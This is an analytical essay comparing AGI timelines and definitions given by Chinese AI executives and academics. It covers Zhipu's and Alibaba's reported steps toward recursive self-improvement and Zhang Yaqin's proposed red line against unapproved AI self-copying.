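On 13 September, Zhipu said it would spend about 60 percent of the net proceeds from a US$5 billion fundraising, or up to US$3 billion, on its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

Four days later, Tang announced the company's first practical result in recursive self-improvement. 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) describes an "Infra Agent" driven by the model GLM-5.3. The agent built the system that runs a sister model, GLM-5.3-Flash, for users on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. It looked for bottlenecks, traced errors in numerical precision, rewrote low-level code, tested the changes in layers and tried again. In under two weeks, the system could handle three times as much work as its first version, at a cost per token (a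 small piece of text that models process) similar to that of mainstream Nvidia chips. Zhipu then offered the model under the false name Ox-Alpha, and users ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it within six days.

All these figures are Zhipu's own. The tripling is the least informative, because the starting point was the agent's untuned first version. The comparison with Nvidia's chips is better evidence, if it holds up, since engineers have spent years learning to use those chips well. The figures don't include a comparison with a human team given the same chips and two weeks.

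The result also falls short of a model building its successor. A faster serving system makes GLM-5.3-Flash cheaper to run but no smarter. It would help research indirectly, by freeing chips. If a hypothetical company used 60 percent of its chips to serve customers and then tripled what each chip could handle, it could serve the same customers with 20 percent and use the freed 40 percent for experiments.

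According to Yicai's summary of his post, Tang thought the real breakthrough was that his team had given the agent layered ways of checking its own work, rather than the speed. Developers need tasks with reliable checks to train the next model, so every job an agent finishes can become practice material for its successors. This seems a stronger argument than the throughput figures, though it doesn't show that the next model has learned from such material. Tang said full recursive self-improvement was still far off, and Zhipu's GLM team likewise said its system could not yet design and train the next model on its own.

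It is harder to say how far off this is. On the day of Tang's post, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published a five-stage road map for recursive self-improvement. At the first stage, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed, and then it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At the last stage, it keeps refining its methods of improvement. The researchers require improvements to last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems. Zhipu's agent chose its own changes, but people built the checks and set the goal, so it probably belongs near the bottom of that scale. The researchers expected software to move through the stages more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, and they gave no timetable.

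On 17 October, Tang told a conference of AI scientists that AI used to be able to learn everything from data but now had to learn from people how to solve complex problems, according to 东方财富网's *智谱唐杰：以前AI从数据中学习，现在AI要向人类学习* (2026). In July he had said that good human data was running out and that systems should create knowledge by competing with one another. The two statements are consistent if he means that people's finished texts are nearly used up while their ways of working remain mostly unrecorded. In that case, a self-training system would still depend on people for some time.

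The journalist Levi Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by 2 November Tang was describing recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI. Tang argued that systems able to improve their own development could transform research and would also create new risks for human oversight. According to Li's headline, he also warned of limits.

Over the year, Tang moved from asking how to get more intelligence for the money to asking how AI could do that work itself. The two questions are related, since a model that does its own engineering is one answer to an efficiency problem. But the change affects what Zhipu is trying to save. In the July letter, Tang accepts that self-training may use extra computing power but says that it saves people and time, which are more precious. He also suspects that foreign companies are planning clusters of one or two million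 chips so that their models can train themselves. If he is right, self-improvement favours whoever has the most chips, and the American lead he worried about in January would matter more.

### Moonshot, MiniMax and 01.AI

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, affirmed the goal of AGI at the January summit but gave no indication of when he expects it. To explain why people should pursue it, he quoted an answer from his company's chatbot, Kimi, that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress.

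The rest of Yang's talk was technical, and he stayed closer to the scaling route than Tang did. He wanted models to learn more from each token and handle longer texts, and he expected this to produce stronger agents. His team had doubled what its model learned per token by changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. If data is scarce, this is much like having twice as much of it. Tang had complained that the next 70 terabytes of data would cost too much, and Yang's method reduces the amount needed.

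Researchers at MiniMax, the start-up Yan Junjie founded, have described a model that takes part in its own development. According to CNA, their article "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution" describes how MiniMax 2.7 updates its memory and builds skills while it runs training experiments, and learns from the experience. Like Zhipu's agent, the model is an early step on the self-improvement route, and the researchers' claim is about what it can do now.

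Kai-Fu Lee heads the start-up 01.AI and the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. In a televised conversation on 4 February, he called 2026 "Year Zero" for companies putting teams of agents to work, according to *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026), a summary on a Fudan University website. Tang counts cooperating agents among the mountains on the way to AGI, but in that conversation Lee treated them as a product that businesses could already use.

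### Dates for the race with America

Zhipu's leaders have been more willing to say when Chinese models will catch up with American ones. In June 2026, someone online asked when a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Fable model. Elon Musk suggested the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long, according to a Wallstreetcn headline.

On 27 November Xiao Lei, the secretary to Zhipu's board, went further in etnet's *【ＡＩ】智譜(02513):中國大模型相對美國機會更多，於未來兩年突圍* (2026). He expected Chinese models to break through within 24 months and perhaps overtake foreign ones, because China was turning to frontier research. He saw no ceiling there and thought Chinese companies would compete better in it than American ones.

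| Date of speaking | Speaker | What the date refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Zhang Peng, Zhipu | AI ahead of people in some respects, far behind in many | 2030 |
| 10 January 2026 | Tang Jie, Zhipu | A new research paradigm | 2026 |
| 4 February 2026 | Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | Companies putting teams of agents to work | 2026 |
| June 2026 | Tang Jie, Zhipu | A Chinese model at Fable's level | Before early 2027 |
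| 11 July 2026 | Tang Jie, Zhipu | End of the "Touch High" investment plan | July 2028 |
| 27 November 2026 | Xiao Lei, Zhipu | Chinese models break through, perhaps overtake | By November 2028 |

Xiao's forecast is hard to reconcile with Tang's suspicion, ten months earlier, that the gap was widening. Zhipu had released stronger models in between, which may have changed minds inside the company. The two men were also speaking in different roles, Tang as a researcher addressing other researchers and Xiao as someone whose job involves dealing with shareholders. Xiao appeared in the same report as finance executives from three other companies, who were promoting their chips and future revenue.

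Like Liang's "one or two years", these are dates for catching up. A Chinese company could have the best model in the world in 2028 and still be far from building a machine that could produce the theory of relativity.

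## What do the heads of the large technology companies expect?

In May 2024, Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said AGI was more than ten years away. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called it inevitable but gave no date, so the two statements are compatible.

### Robin Li's ten years

On 22 May 2024, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, Li said that a lot of people expected AGI in perhaps two years or five, but that he thought it was "more than 10 years away", according to NBC Bay Area. Yicai Global's *AI Tech Is Not Improving Fast Enough, Baidu CEO Says* reports the same figure.

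Li defined AGI as a computer as smart as a human, or sometimes smarter. This is an ordinary threshold, far below Tang Jie's relativity standard, though Li didn't say which human he had in mind or whether physical skills counted.

Li gave two reasons: the most powerful models were "far from that", and nobody knew how to reach that level of intelligence. The first reason is dated, because he was talking about the models of May 2024, which came before the chain-of-thought reasoning that Liang Wenfeng calls the step for 2025. The second may still hold, but it doesn't support a figure of ten years. If nobody knows the method, someone could find it next year or in fifty years, so the estimate should be a very wide range. Li would need another premise to rule out the next ten years, perhaps that a discovery of this size takes years to make and more years to turn into a working system.

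In July 2024, two months after Li's forecast, Liang gave his own of "two, five, or ten years". Only the ten-year figure is compatible with Li's, since it falls in July 2034, two months after Li's earliest date.

Li told the Paris audience that he feared AI was improving too slowly. He said that while everyone else was shocked by its speed, "to me it's still not fast enough."

Baidu's business at the time depended on what people could do with existing models. Its chief executive, Robin Li, said everybody in the United States and Europe was trying to build the most powerful model, while people in China increasingly asked what the "super app" of the AI age would be, according to China Daily's *Baidu CEO talks AI at 2024 VivaTech* (2024). He could not find one anywhere. The big mobile apps had between a few hundred million and a billion daily users, and no app built around AI came close. He argued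 that working on applications would also improve the underlying models.

This strategy makes sense if AGI is more than ten years away, because a company can't wait that long for revenue. It also gives the head of an applications business a reason to prefer a long estimate, and his remarks don't show whether the strategy or the estimate came first.

Li's priorities had changed little by 2026. In an interview with TIME (Campbell, 2026), he put applications ahead of chips or models alone, and contrasted China's pragmatic policy with an American "Manhattan Project" approach to AGI. These views about where countries should spend their effort are consistent with a long timeline for AGI, but they don't show that he still holds his 2024 estimate, which he made before two years of rapid progress and might now put differently.

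### Eddie Wu's road to superintelligence

Wu spoke on 24 September 2025 at Apsara, Alibaba's annual cloud-computing conference in Hangzhou. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) gives a full English text of the speech. Wu defines AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities and says that achieving it "now appears inevitable". He sees AGI as a starting point and ASI as the goal, which he describes as a system that surpasses human cognition and can improve itself.

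*阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* (李, 2025) reports Wu as saying that AGI is already a 确定性事件, an event certain to happen, without the small hedge "now appears." Even this stronger claim has no deadline, so it can never be proven false or scored against Li's estimate or anyone else's.

Wu describes three stages on the way to ASI:

| Stage | Relation to people | What AI does | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence of intelligence | Learns from them | Acquires general knowledge and reasoning from text | The past few years |
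| Autonomous action | Assists them | Uses tools, writes code, carries out complex tasks | Now |
| Self-iteration | Surpasses them | Learns from raw data and improves itself | No date |

The second stage depends on tools, above all coding. Wu says an agent that can write its own software could in theory take on problems of any complexity, and he calls better coding a necessary step toward AGI.

The third stage needs raw data from the physical world and self-learning. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, code and writing, where people have already put the knowledge into text, while elsewhere it works mostly from human summaries. Wu gives the example of a car company planning next year's model. An AI that reads customer surveys has only second-hand opinions to work from, but one with all the data from the vehicles might design a better car than any committee could. Self-learning means that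 models build their own training systems and adjust themselves after every interaction.

Liang says a system must at least be able to learn continually before it counts as AGI, but Wu puts continual learning in the third stage, after AGI, as part of what produces superintelligence. A system could therefore count as AGI for Wu but not for Liang, so Wu would probably give an earlier year for AGI even if the two agreed about every technical step.

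The speech has one year in it that looks like a forecast. Wu expected the energy use of Alibaba Cloud's data centres to be ten times its 2022 level by 2032, and said that investment on this scale would help to "welcome the era of ASI". Tenfold growth over ten years is about 26 percent a year:

10^(1/10) ≈ 1.26

This is a plan for buildings and electricity. Wu doesn't say that ASI will exist when the data centres do.

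### Is Alibaba already in the AGI stage?

In September 2024 Wu had said that AI was developing faster than anything in history but that "we remain in the early stages of the AGI transformation" (Alibaba Cloud, 2024). On 7 November 2025, six weeks after the Apsara speech, he told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that the industry was at the very beginning of the second stage, which he described as the transition toward AGI. He added that ASI "remains far in the future".

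*The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports in its introduction that Wu said AGI is "no longer just a concept but a present reality". In the edited transcript below the introduction, Wu speaks only of a transition and its beginning. A reader who relied on the introduction alone would wrongly conclude that Wu believed AGI had arrived in 2025.

In the Wuzhen speech he also said he was confident that China would reach the State Council's 2035 goal of a new stage of "smart" economic and social development. That goal concerns the spread of AI through the economy, and China could meet it with systems well short of AGI.

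Wu's September speech surprised observers more by its ambition than by its timing. In a guest column for ChinaTalk, Afra called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Afra wrote that people in the industry talk about AGI constantly but mostly don't believe in it, and thought that Wu did. The editor who introduced the column also thought Wu seemed sincere, but suspected that Alibaba's cloud growth and the jump in its share price explained the speech more than his beliefs did. Wu had told the same audience that only five or six "super AI clouds" worldwide might be able to meet future demand, and that Alibaba intended to run one.

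### A thousand times human thinking

Wu gave no date at the next Apsara conference, on 22 September 2026. Alibaba (2026) quotes him as saying that machine thinking amounts to less than 3 percent of human thinking today and might eventually reach 1,000 times the amount of human thinking. Lianhe Zaobao's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026) reports that machines would then do 99.9 percent of the thinking.

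It is tempting to work out a year from this. Going from 3 percent to 1,000 times requires growth of at least 33,000-fold:

1,000 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 33,000

That is about 15 doublings. Wu said in 2025 that token use was doubling every two to three months. At that rate, 15 doublings of machine thinking would take 30 to 45 months and end between March 2029 and June 2030. Wu did not make this calculation, and it would be a poor forecast, since growth that fast would soon be limited by the supply of chips and electricity. Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) reports him saying that supply already lagged far behind demand.

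Even if Wu's year is correct, it would not be a date for AGI, because it refers to the share of thinking that machines do, while AGI is defined by the range of what a system can do. Wu compares thinking with physical work, 99.9 percent of which machines already do. But engines reached that share by moving enormous loads, and robots still struggle to pick up a cup. Machines could reach the same share of thinking by doing large amounts of routine work while people remained better at some kinds of thinking.

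The same conference did bring news about the third stage. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) reports that Wu now calls recursive self-improvement the concrete path to superintelligence. Alibaba said that its model Qwen3.8-Max had spent more than a month designing experiments, preparing data and diagnosing its own errors, and had completed 33 rounds of improvement. Its score on a combined index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45.

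It is unclear how much the model did alone. Alibaba describes the runs as fully automated, and the Chinese report says people took no part. Khaleej Times, however, reports that Wu credited the team with making progress with "limited human involvement", though he may have been describing the wider programme. The Chinese report also attributes the five points to self-improvement and other training techniques together, so they don't measure the effect of self-improvement alone. Neither report mentions the raw data from the physical world that Wu had called essential a year earlier.

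Alibaba was meanwhile planning models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 2.4 trillion in its largest model at the time. Wu also set a new 2032 target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. He again gave a date for the infrastructure but not for ASI.

### Tencent and ByteDance

Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat. In June 2026 he said at a company event in Beijing that his personal goal was to build a "long-term AGI organisation" in China. NDTV, quoting the American broadcaster CNBC, reports that he thought this would take investment in basic research, product development and frontier exploration.

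Yao used "long-term" to describe the organisation, which suggests that he doesn't expect to finish soon. But a laboratory can plan to continue after AGI arrives, so the word is weak evidence about when he expects it. The rest of his remarks were about the market, which he expected to be worth trillions of dollars. He thought China might do best with smaller, cheaper models that handle everyday tasks reliably. He also said that ChatGPT and Claude would not be the only super-apps, whereas Li had been unable to find any two years earlier.

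ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has shown its interest in AGI mainly by hiring. In early 2025 Wu Yonghui, a research vice president at Google DeepMind, moved to China to lead research at ByteDance's Seed laboratory. Companies hire people like him whether they expect AGI in five years or in thirty, so his move is little evidence of when ByteDance expects it.

### Catching up is a different question

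At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Yao had given a more specific timeframe, but for China catching up in AI. The moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years. Yao called that a realistic time for China to catch up, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, who then led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company passing OpenAI or Anthropic in that time at less than 20 percent.

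The moderator set the time horizon, and Lin and Yao might have chosen other years if he had simply asked when. They also disagree less than it first appears, because beating the American companies is harder than matching them. Someone could give China an even chance of matching them by 2031 and a 15 percent chance of beating them, and agree with both men.

Lin was pessimistic largely because China has less computing power. In ChinaTalk's translation, he estimates that America may have 10 to 100 times as much. The gap in computing power for research is probably even larger, since by his account American companies put a huge share of their chips into the next generation of models, while his own side uses most of its chips just to serve customers.

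Closing such a gap in five years would be very hard. Suppose American computing power doubled every year. To draw level, China's would have to grow about 3.2-fold every year if the gap is tenfold, and fivefold every year if it is a hundredfold:

2 × 10^(1/5) ≈ 3.2

2 × 100^(1/5) ≈ 5.0

Lin didn't think China needed to match every chip. He said that rich laboratories waste some of their chips and that scarcity forces engineers to make software and hardware work well together. He wondered whether engineers could design the next model and the next chip together. He thought people in China were becoming more willing to take risks and that innovation might follow, though he said the probability "isn't very large, but it is real".

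Yao said China would have to make its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips, develop better software for using those chips, and find business customers willing to pay. But he thought the biggest problem was a shortage of people willing to take risks. Chinese teams can reproduce a method within months once someone has proved that it works, but far fewer people want to spend years on long-term memory or continual learning, which nobody yet knows how to do.

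His remark about months explains how a person could expect AGI soon and still expect China to be behind. The two expectations concern different quantities:

date of Chinese AGI = date of the first AGI anywhere + China's lag

A forecaster could expect China to have AGI soon without expecting it to lead. If an American company built AGI in 2029 and Chinese companies followed a year later, China would have AGI in 2030, four years before Li's earliest date. The forecaster could accept Lin's odds without changing either year. A forecaster could also expect Chinese companies to catch up soon without reaching AGI. Liang told his investors that Chinese models might draw roughly level in one or two years and that the result would still not be AGI.

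The lag may not stay constant, though. If AI systems begin to do most of the research on their successors, the company with the best system and the most chips could pull away, and methods that used to take months to copy might take much longer. In that case, an early date for AGI would make catching up harder. Yao's answer in January is perhaps weak evidence that he didn't expect this to happen by 2031, because a company could realistically join the race in five years only if nobody had won it by then. However, he was answering the question he had been given.

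Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, rejects the American way of judging the AI race. In Beijing on 22 March 2026, he said the winner would be whoever got AI used most widely, rather than whoever trained the strongest model, according to 陳 in *繞開晶片弱項！蔡崇信曝中國AI優勢靠三張底牌*. He listed cheap and plentiful electricity, open models and the world's largest manufacturing sector as Chinese advantages. The article points out that this measure suits a company that sells cloud services and leaves out China's dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment. By Tsai's measure, China could win even if Lin's odds stayed below 20 percent and AGI were still more than ten years away.

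## What do institute heads and academicians expect?

Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University expects AGI around 2040. Zhu Songchun and Huang Tiejun, who lead two other Beijing institutes, each say it already exists in an early or partial form. The three disagree about technology, but most of the difference in their timelines comes from how each defines AGI.

### Zhang Yaqin's three horizons

In a paper of 6 June 2024, *人工智能发展的一些观点*, Zhang Yaqin forecast AGI in 15 to 20 years. He divided the path to AGI into three kinds of intelligence, each with what he calls a "new Turing test" that AI has to pass. In the original test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

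- **Informational intelligence**, in 0 to 5 years: understanding and producing language, images, sound and video.
- **Physical intelligence**, in 0 to 10 years: understanding the physical environment and acting in it, as robots and driverless cars do.
- **Biological intelligence**, in 0 to 20 years: connecting large models to living bodies, through work on brain-computer interfaces, drugs and the life sciences.

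The zero at the start of each range probably marks when the work begins, not when AI could first pass, so the second number is the one that matters. If all three kinds could arrive in a year or two, AGI could too, but Zhang gives it a minimum of 15 years.

In a March 2025 interview at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, Zhang Yaqin estimated that informational intelligence would take about five years, physical intelligence ten and biological intelligence 15 to 20 (陈子帅, 2025, *中国工程院院士张亚勤在博鳌接受《环球时报》专访*). In a conversation with the economist Zhu Min the same year, he gave four years for informational intelligence.

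| Date of speaking | Informational | Physical | Biological, and AGI as he defines it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | By 2029 | By 2034 | 2039–2044 | Zhang |
| March 2025 | About 2030 | About 2035 | 2040–2045 | 陈子帅 |
| 2025 | About 2029 | About 2035 | 2040–2045 | Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance |
| June 2026 | No date | "ChatGPT moment" about 2031 | Later than physical | Yicai Global |

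The forecast barely changed between 2024 and 2025. The date for informational intelligence stayed at 2029 or 2030, and the two longer dates became a year later, which may only reflect the use of round numbers.

The choice of column matters more. Informational intelligence comes closest to the usual definition of AGI, which would put Zhang's forecast at about 2030. If AGI must also include physical skills, the forecast moves to 2034 or 2035. Zhang's own date for AGI is between 2039 and 2045. Depending on the definition, a headline could therefore give any year from 2029 to 2045 without misquoting him.

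The choice also determines whether Zhang agrees with Li, who put AGI more than ten years away. Zhang's longest horizon is consistent with Li's estimate, but his shortest has informational intelligence arriving five years before Li's earliest date.

### Does his definition need 20 years?

At Boao, Zhang defined AGI as surpassing the vast majority of people on the vast majority of tasks, and said that "vast majority" meant more than 95 percent. His wording doesn't make clear whether the 95 percent applies to people, tasks or both. If it applies to both, his definition is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. Hardly anyone ranks in the top 5 percent at more than a few skills, so a system that did so at 95 percent of tasks would be a better all-rounder than any human.

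Even so, the definition doesn't obviously require the third stage. Nobody can rank people by how well they connect a model to a living body. Drug design is a task people can be ranked on, but it consists of reasoning and laboratory work, which belong to the first two stages. On this reading, AI could meet Zhang's definition soon after it masters the physical world, around 2035, and the last five to ten years of his forecast depend on the idea that biology is part of general intelligence. He doesn't argue for that idea in the paper or the interview.

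A more generous reading is that the extra time is for meeting a higher standard, which takes longest in biology. Zhang describes the first stage as reaching human level, and getting from there to beating 95 percent of people may take years more. He may well intend both readings.

### The part that readers can check

Zhang leaves the "new Turing test" vague except for driverless cars, which he expects to be the first physical AI to pass it. In 2024 he said that to pass, they must be at least ten times safer than human drivers and drive in a natural way that takes account of their passengers' habits.

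He predicted that in 2025 driverless cars would drive as well as an experienced person in one large city with complicated traffic, which would be their "ChatGPT moment". He expected one new car in ten to be Level 4 by 2030, meaning it could drive itself without human help under set conditions.

In a 2025 journal editorial, *抓住人工智能大机遇*, he kept the one-in-ten forecast for 2030. But he now expected autonomous driving to have a "DeepSeek moment" by that year, and he did not mention the milestone he had set for 2025. In June 2026 he told Yicai Global that the technology for autonomous driving was mature and the remaining work was large-scale operation and regulation. He thought household robots faced much greater obstacles because homes vary so much.

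His most concrete statement about robots is also in the editorial. He expects them to approach or reach human dexterity and adaptability around 2035, which matches his ten-year forecast for physical intelligence. In March 2025 he said robots might outnumber people within ten years, since they would cost about as much as a phone and everyone would want one. In June 2026, Yicai reported that robots would "eventually" outnumber people. He may have softened his forecast, or the reporter may have changed the wording.

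### Why he expects it to take this long

Zhang argued in the last of five points in his 2024 paper that large models lead to AGI, and he expected them to remain the main route for ten years. But he considered their present design slow and wasteful of energy compared with the human brain. He wanted new algorithms a hundred times more efficient, and predicted that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, would be replaced within five years. He uses "will" in the heading for this prediction but only "may" in the text below.

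By 2025 he was writing that the returns from scaling pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, were flattening. He saw the gains moving to the computing power that a model uses when it answers, and to agents. He also noted that the length of task AI can handle was doubling every seven months. Over the four years he gave informational intelligence, that would be growth of more than a hundredfold:

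2^(48/7) ≈ 116

A system that could manage a one-hour task at the start of the four years could manage a task of about three working weeks by the end. Zhang doesn't make this calculation, and the trend might not last. The calculation makes four years look reasonable for work on a computer, but it has almost no bearing on how long a robot will take to learn to handle a cup.

His forecast also doesn't use the idea that AI will improve itself, which Tang Jie and Eddie Wu rely on most. In the 2024 paper he proposed a red line that no AI system should copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This would permit the kind of supervised work that Zhipu and Alibaba report, but rule out a system that keeps improving on its own.

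An undated text on the website of Zhang's institute, 清华大学智能产业研究院, compares AI's present stage to the early days of the Netscape browser, when the internet had its basic systems and the public was just starting to use them. It also suggests that AI could become a superintelligence beyond any individual by absorbing the knowledge of all humanity. This idea fits poorly with Zhang's order of events, since such a superintelligence would seem to need only the informational stage. Wu and Tang, by contrast, put superintelligence after AGI.

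### Zhu Songchun's alternative

Zhu Songchun, a specialist in computer vision and statistics, worked in the United States for 28 years before returning to China in September 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He rejects the emphasis on data and computing power partly because of its effect on companies outside the United States. According to Yuan's report of a forum at Peking University on 11 January 2025, Zhu described a "U.S.-dominated narrative" in which data, computing power and chips are barriers that other countries can't overcome. He argued that companies elsewhere that believe this lose confidence and invest less, capital flows to America, and the gap grows. He recommended playing Go, a board game in which the whole position counts for more than any single fight.

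This argument is about the effects of a belief, and the belief could still be true. Liang Wenfeng has no interest in promoting an American story, and he considers the shortage of chips his company's main constraint.

Zhu also makes a separate technical argument. Hannas and colleagues devote a study to Chinese scientists' criticism of language models, and Zhu is unusual among these critics in having built a system on a different principle. His institute calls the principle "small data, big tasks" in its brochure *迈向通用人工智能* (2026). The institute trains an agent on a wide range of tasks in a simulated world, where objects obey physical laws and actions have consequences, rather than on an enormous amount of text. It hopes the agent will learn from relatively few examples, as a child does.

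The agent has two parts, which the institute labels U and V. U represents how the world and human society work, and V represents what the agent values. V drives U, so the agent finds its own tasks instead of waiting for instructions. For example, an agent with only U could predict that a cup at the edge of a table will fall if someone knocks it. An agent that also cares about the cup or its owner would move it before anyone asked.

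The institute accordingly defines AGI as an agent that can autonomously perceive, think, decide, learn, act and cooperate with others, in keeping with human feelings, ethics and morals. Most other definitions concern only ability, but under this one a machine that outperformed everyone at everything would not qualify if it had no moral sense.

### Does Zhu date AGI?

In a conversation on the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, reproduced by Geopolitechs, Zhu called AGI "a big mathematical space" and described his simulated child, Tong Tong, as learning step by step to deal with more of it. She began with toys on a desktop and later gained a family, including a younger brother, Tian Tian. In the virtual town, one of her tasks was to find out who was responsible for a stray cat that had apparently scratched a woman. She had to go back and forth between residents to do this.

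If AGI is a space that an agent gradually explores, it won't arrive on a single day, which may be why neither the conversation nor the brochure contains a date. Zhu sees the remaining work as expanding what Tong Tong can do. His institute measures progress with its own five-level test, which covers vision, language, cognition, movement, learning and values. It draws on the tests psychologists use to follow infant development.

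The institute reports, after many comparative tests, that Tong Tong has reached the intelligence of a child of five or six. Zhu's team built the agent, its environment and the test it took, so outside scientists would need to repeat the result before anyone could rely on it. The brochure describes Tong Tong as a "prototype" of an AGI system, which is slightly more modest than Zhu's "really the first AGI agent".

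The usual AGI threshold compares AI with adults, so a five-year-old would not meet it. A child's age is also a poor scale for comparing Tong Tong with a language model, because today's chatbots can solve mathematics problems that no five-year-old could attempt, while most five-year-olds notice without a prompt that someone in the room needs help. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to calculate that Tong Tong will grow up in twelve or thirteen years and record that as Zhu's forecast.

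In March 2025 Zhu pointed to progress in the cognitive abilities of an upgraded system, which he said could serve as a "brain" for robots. Global Times also quoted Aslan Tarik, the technology chief of a Beijing robotics company, who expected significant advances in two to three years. His is the only timeline connected with this work that looks like a forecast, and he was talking about uses in factories, cities and care for the elderly.

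The institute next aims to go from one agent to a whole society. It plans simulations of anywhere from a handful of agents, enough to model a company, to as many as ten billion, enough to model a civilisation. It gives no year for this either.

Zhu's complaint that companies use the term "AGI" to raise money also applies to firms close to his own institute. The institute's brochure advertises a firm developing what it calls the world's first dedicated AGI chip, and refers to creating the next technology giant worth a trillion. Another firm, which makes expressive faces for robots and presents itself as infrastructure for AGI in the real world, is seeking 30 million yuan from investors at a valuation of about 300 million. Zhu's criticism may still be fair, but it should apply to everyone. He returned to independent thinking in a long speech of July 2026, *朱松纯两万字演讲*, which opens with people's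 fear that AI agents will replace or sideline them.

### Mu-ming Poo's five years

Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist and academician, is academic director of a Chinese Academy of Sciences centre for brain science and intelligence technology. In 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, he told the newspaper *Liberation Daily* that the language-model and brain-inspired approaches to AI would converge within five years, as the humanoid-robot industry took off. CSET's *Mu-ming Poo* gives this forecast in its summary of the interview.

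Brain-inspired researchers copy features of the nervous system, such as cells that use energy only when they fire, or connections that keep changing with experience. Poo expects this research and language model research to merge into one field by about 2030. His forecast covers how people will build AI, but not what the AI will be able to do. The fields could merge by then and still produce a system that can't learn a new job. Or a company could reach AGI in 2028 with a language model that borrows nothing further from the brain, in which case AGI would arrive before Poo's date but he would be wrong about the method.

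Even as a claim about method, the forecast would be hard to score, because the two fields have never been fully separate. Language models are neural networks, a design that began as a simplified model of brain cells. A clearer test would be whether leading companies adopt something specific from neuroscience. Continual learning is a good candidate, since brains do it and Liang says nobody has found a way to make models do it.

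The setting probably affected the answer. Scientists were then drawing up the five-year plan for the second phase of the China Brain Project, a national research programme. The newspaper asked whether anyone still needed to study the brain when language models seemed stronger in many respects. A forecast that the two approaches will meet gives neuroscience a place in the future of AI, and this forecast covers about the same five years as the plan.

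Poo's view of DeepSeek is consistent with his forecast. He regarded R1 as very fast progress "from 1 to 100" rather than a fundamental breakthrough like the Transformer, and argued that such progress can matter more than the original step from zero to one. Merging two existing approaches would be similar progress.

### Huang Tiejun and the AGI that is already here

Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is separate from Zhu's institute despite the similar name. In a 2026 interview, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he said that AGI "has already been realized to a certain extent".

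He said that if AGI means a system with self-awareness, which he believes was the original idea in the 1990s, nobody has achieved it, or at least the question is open. If it means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as people do, "then I believe we already have it". His evidence is that today's large models are more capable than many people and can pass for human in conversation.

Huang dates the decisive step to 2018, when the first GPT model combined the Transformer with next-token prediction. He calls this autoregressive approach the path to AGI. Zhang Yaqin listed autoregression alongside the Transformer among the methods he expected to lose their place, so he and Huang disagree about which method will still matter in 2029.

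Huang's academy tested the idea on other kinds of data. Its model Emu3 treats pictures, video and robot movements as sequences of tokens, just like words, and predicts the next token. According to Huang, it performs about as well as specialised systems at both understanding and generating images, and a version that controls a robot matches models designed for that purpose on a test of long tasks. The academy published the work in *Nature* in February 2026. The results are good evidence that one method can handle many kinds of data, but much weaker evidence that it will reach human level in all of them. Huang described the extension to every kind of data as "still just our belief".

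He also answers the argument that AGI must be far off because nobody understands how to build it. He pointed out that the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was a mature science, and that anyone who demands a complete theory first might not have AI in 300 years. This weakens Li's second reason for a long horizon, since builders could succeed without the understanding that Li finds missing. The comparison is less useful for judging whether AGI has arrived, because general intelligence, as Huang's two definitions show, has no sign as obvious as a plane in the air.

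Later in the interview, Huang set a much higher standard. He said that text and images from the internet are not enough for "true general intelligence", and that training should also draw on scientific experiments and measurements of molecules. Because the world is infinitely complex, he said, models can only keep getting closer to it. For Huang, then, general intelligence is already here in one sense and has no end point in another, and neither sense provides a year for its arrival.

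### Huang's date for robots

Huang did give a timeline for robots. At his academy's annual conference on 13 June 2026, he told reporters that robots could reach human level in everyday work in the next two or three years, according to 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026). That implies 2028 or 2029. He said this depended on engineers solving how robots understand physical common sense and control their energy use.

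Nine days earlier, Yicai had reported that Zhang Yaqin expected a ChatGPT-style breakthrough in physical AI in about five years. This milestone sounds easier than Huang's, because a technology can break through long before it matches people, but Zhang expects it two or three years later. He expects human-level dexterity in 2035, six years after the latest year in Huang's estimate.

The phrase "everyday work" may explain some of this. If Huang means a few repeated tasks in a warehouse or factory, two or three years is a moderate forecast. But in the same interview, he said his academy was pursuing robots that could cope with any situation, as people do. He thought this would require a world model that covered perception, understanding and action together, and said that work was still at an early stage. It is hard to see how it could finish by 2029. The wording comes from the outlet's summary,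 so Huang may have stated the condition more prominently when he spoke.

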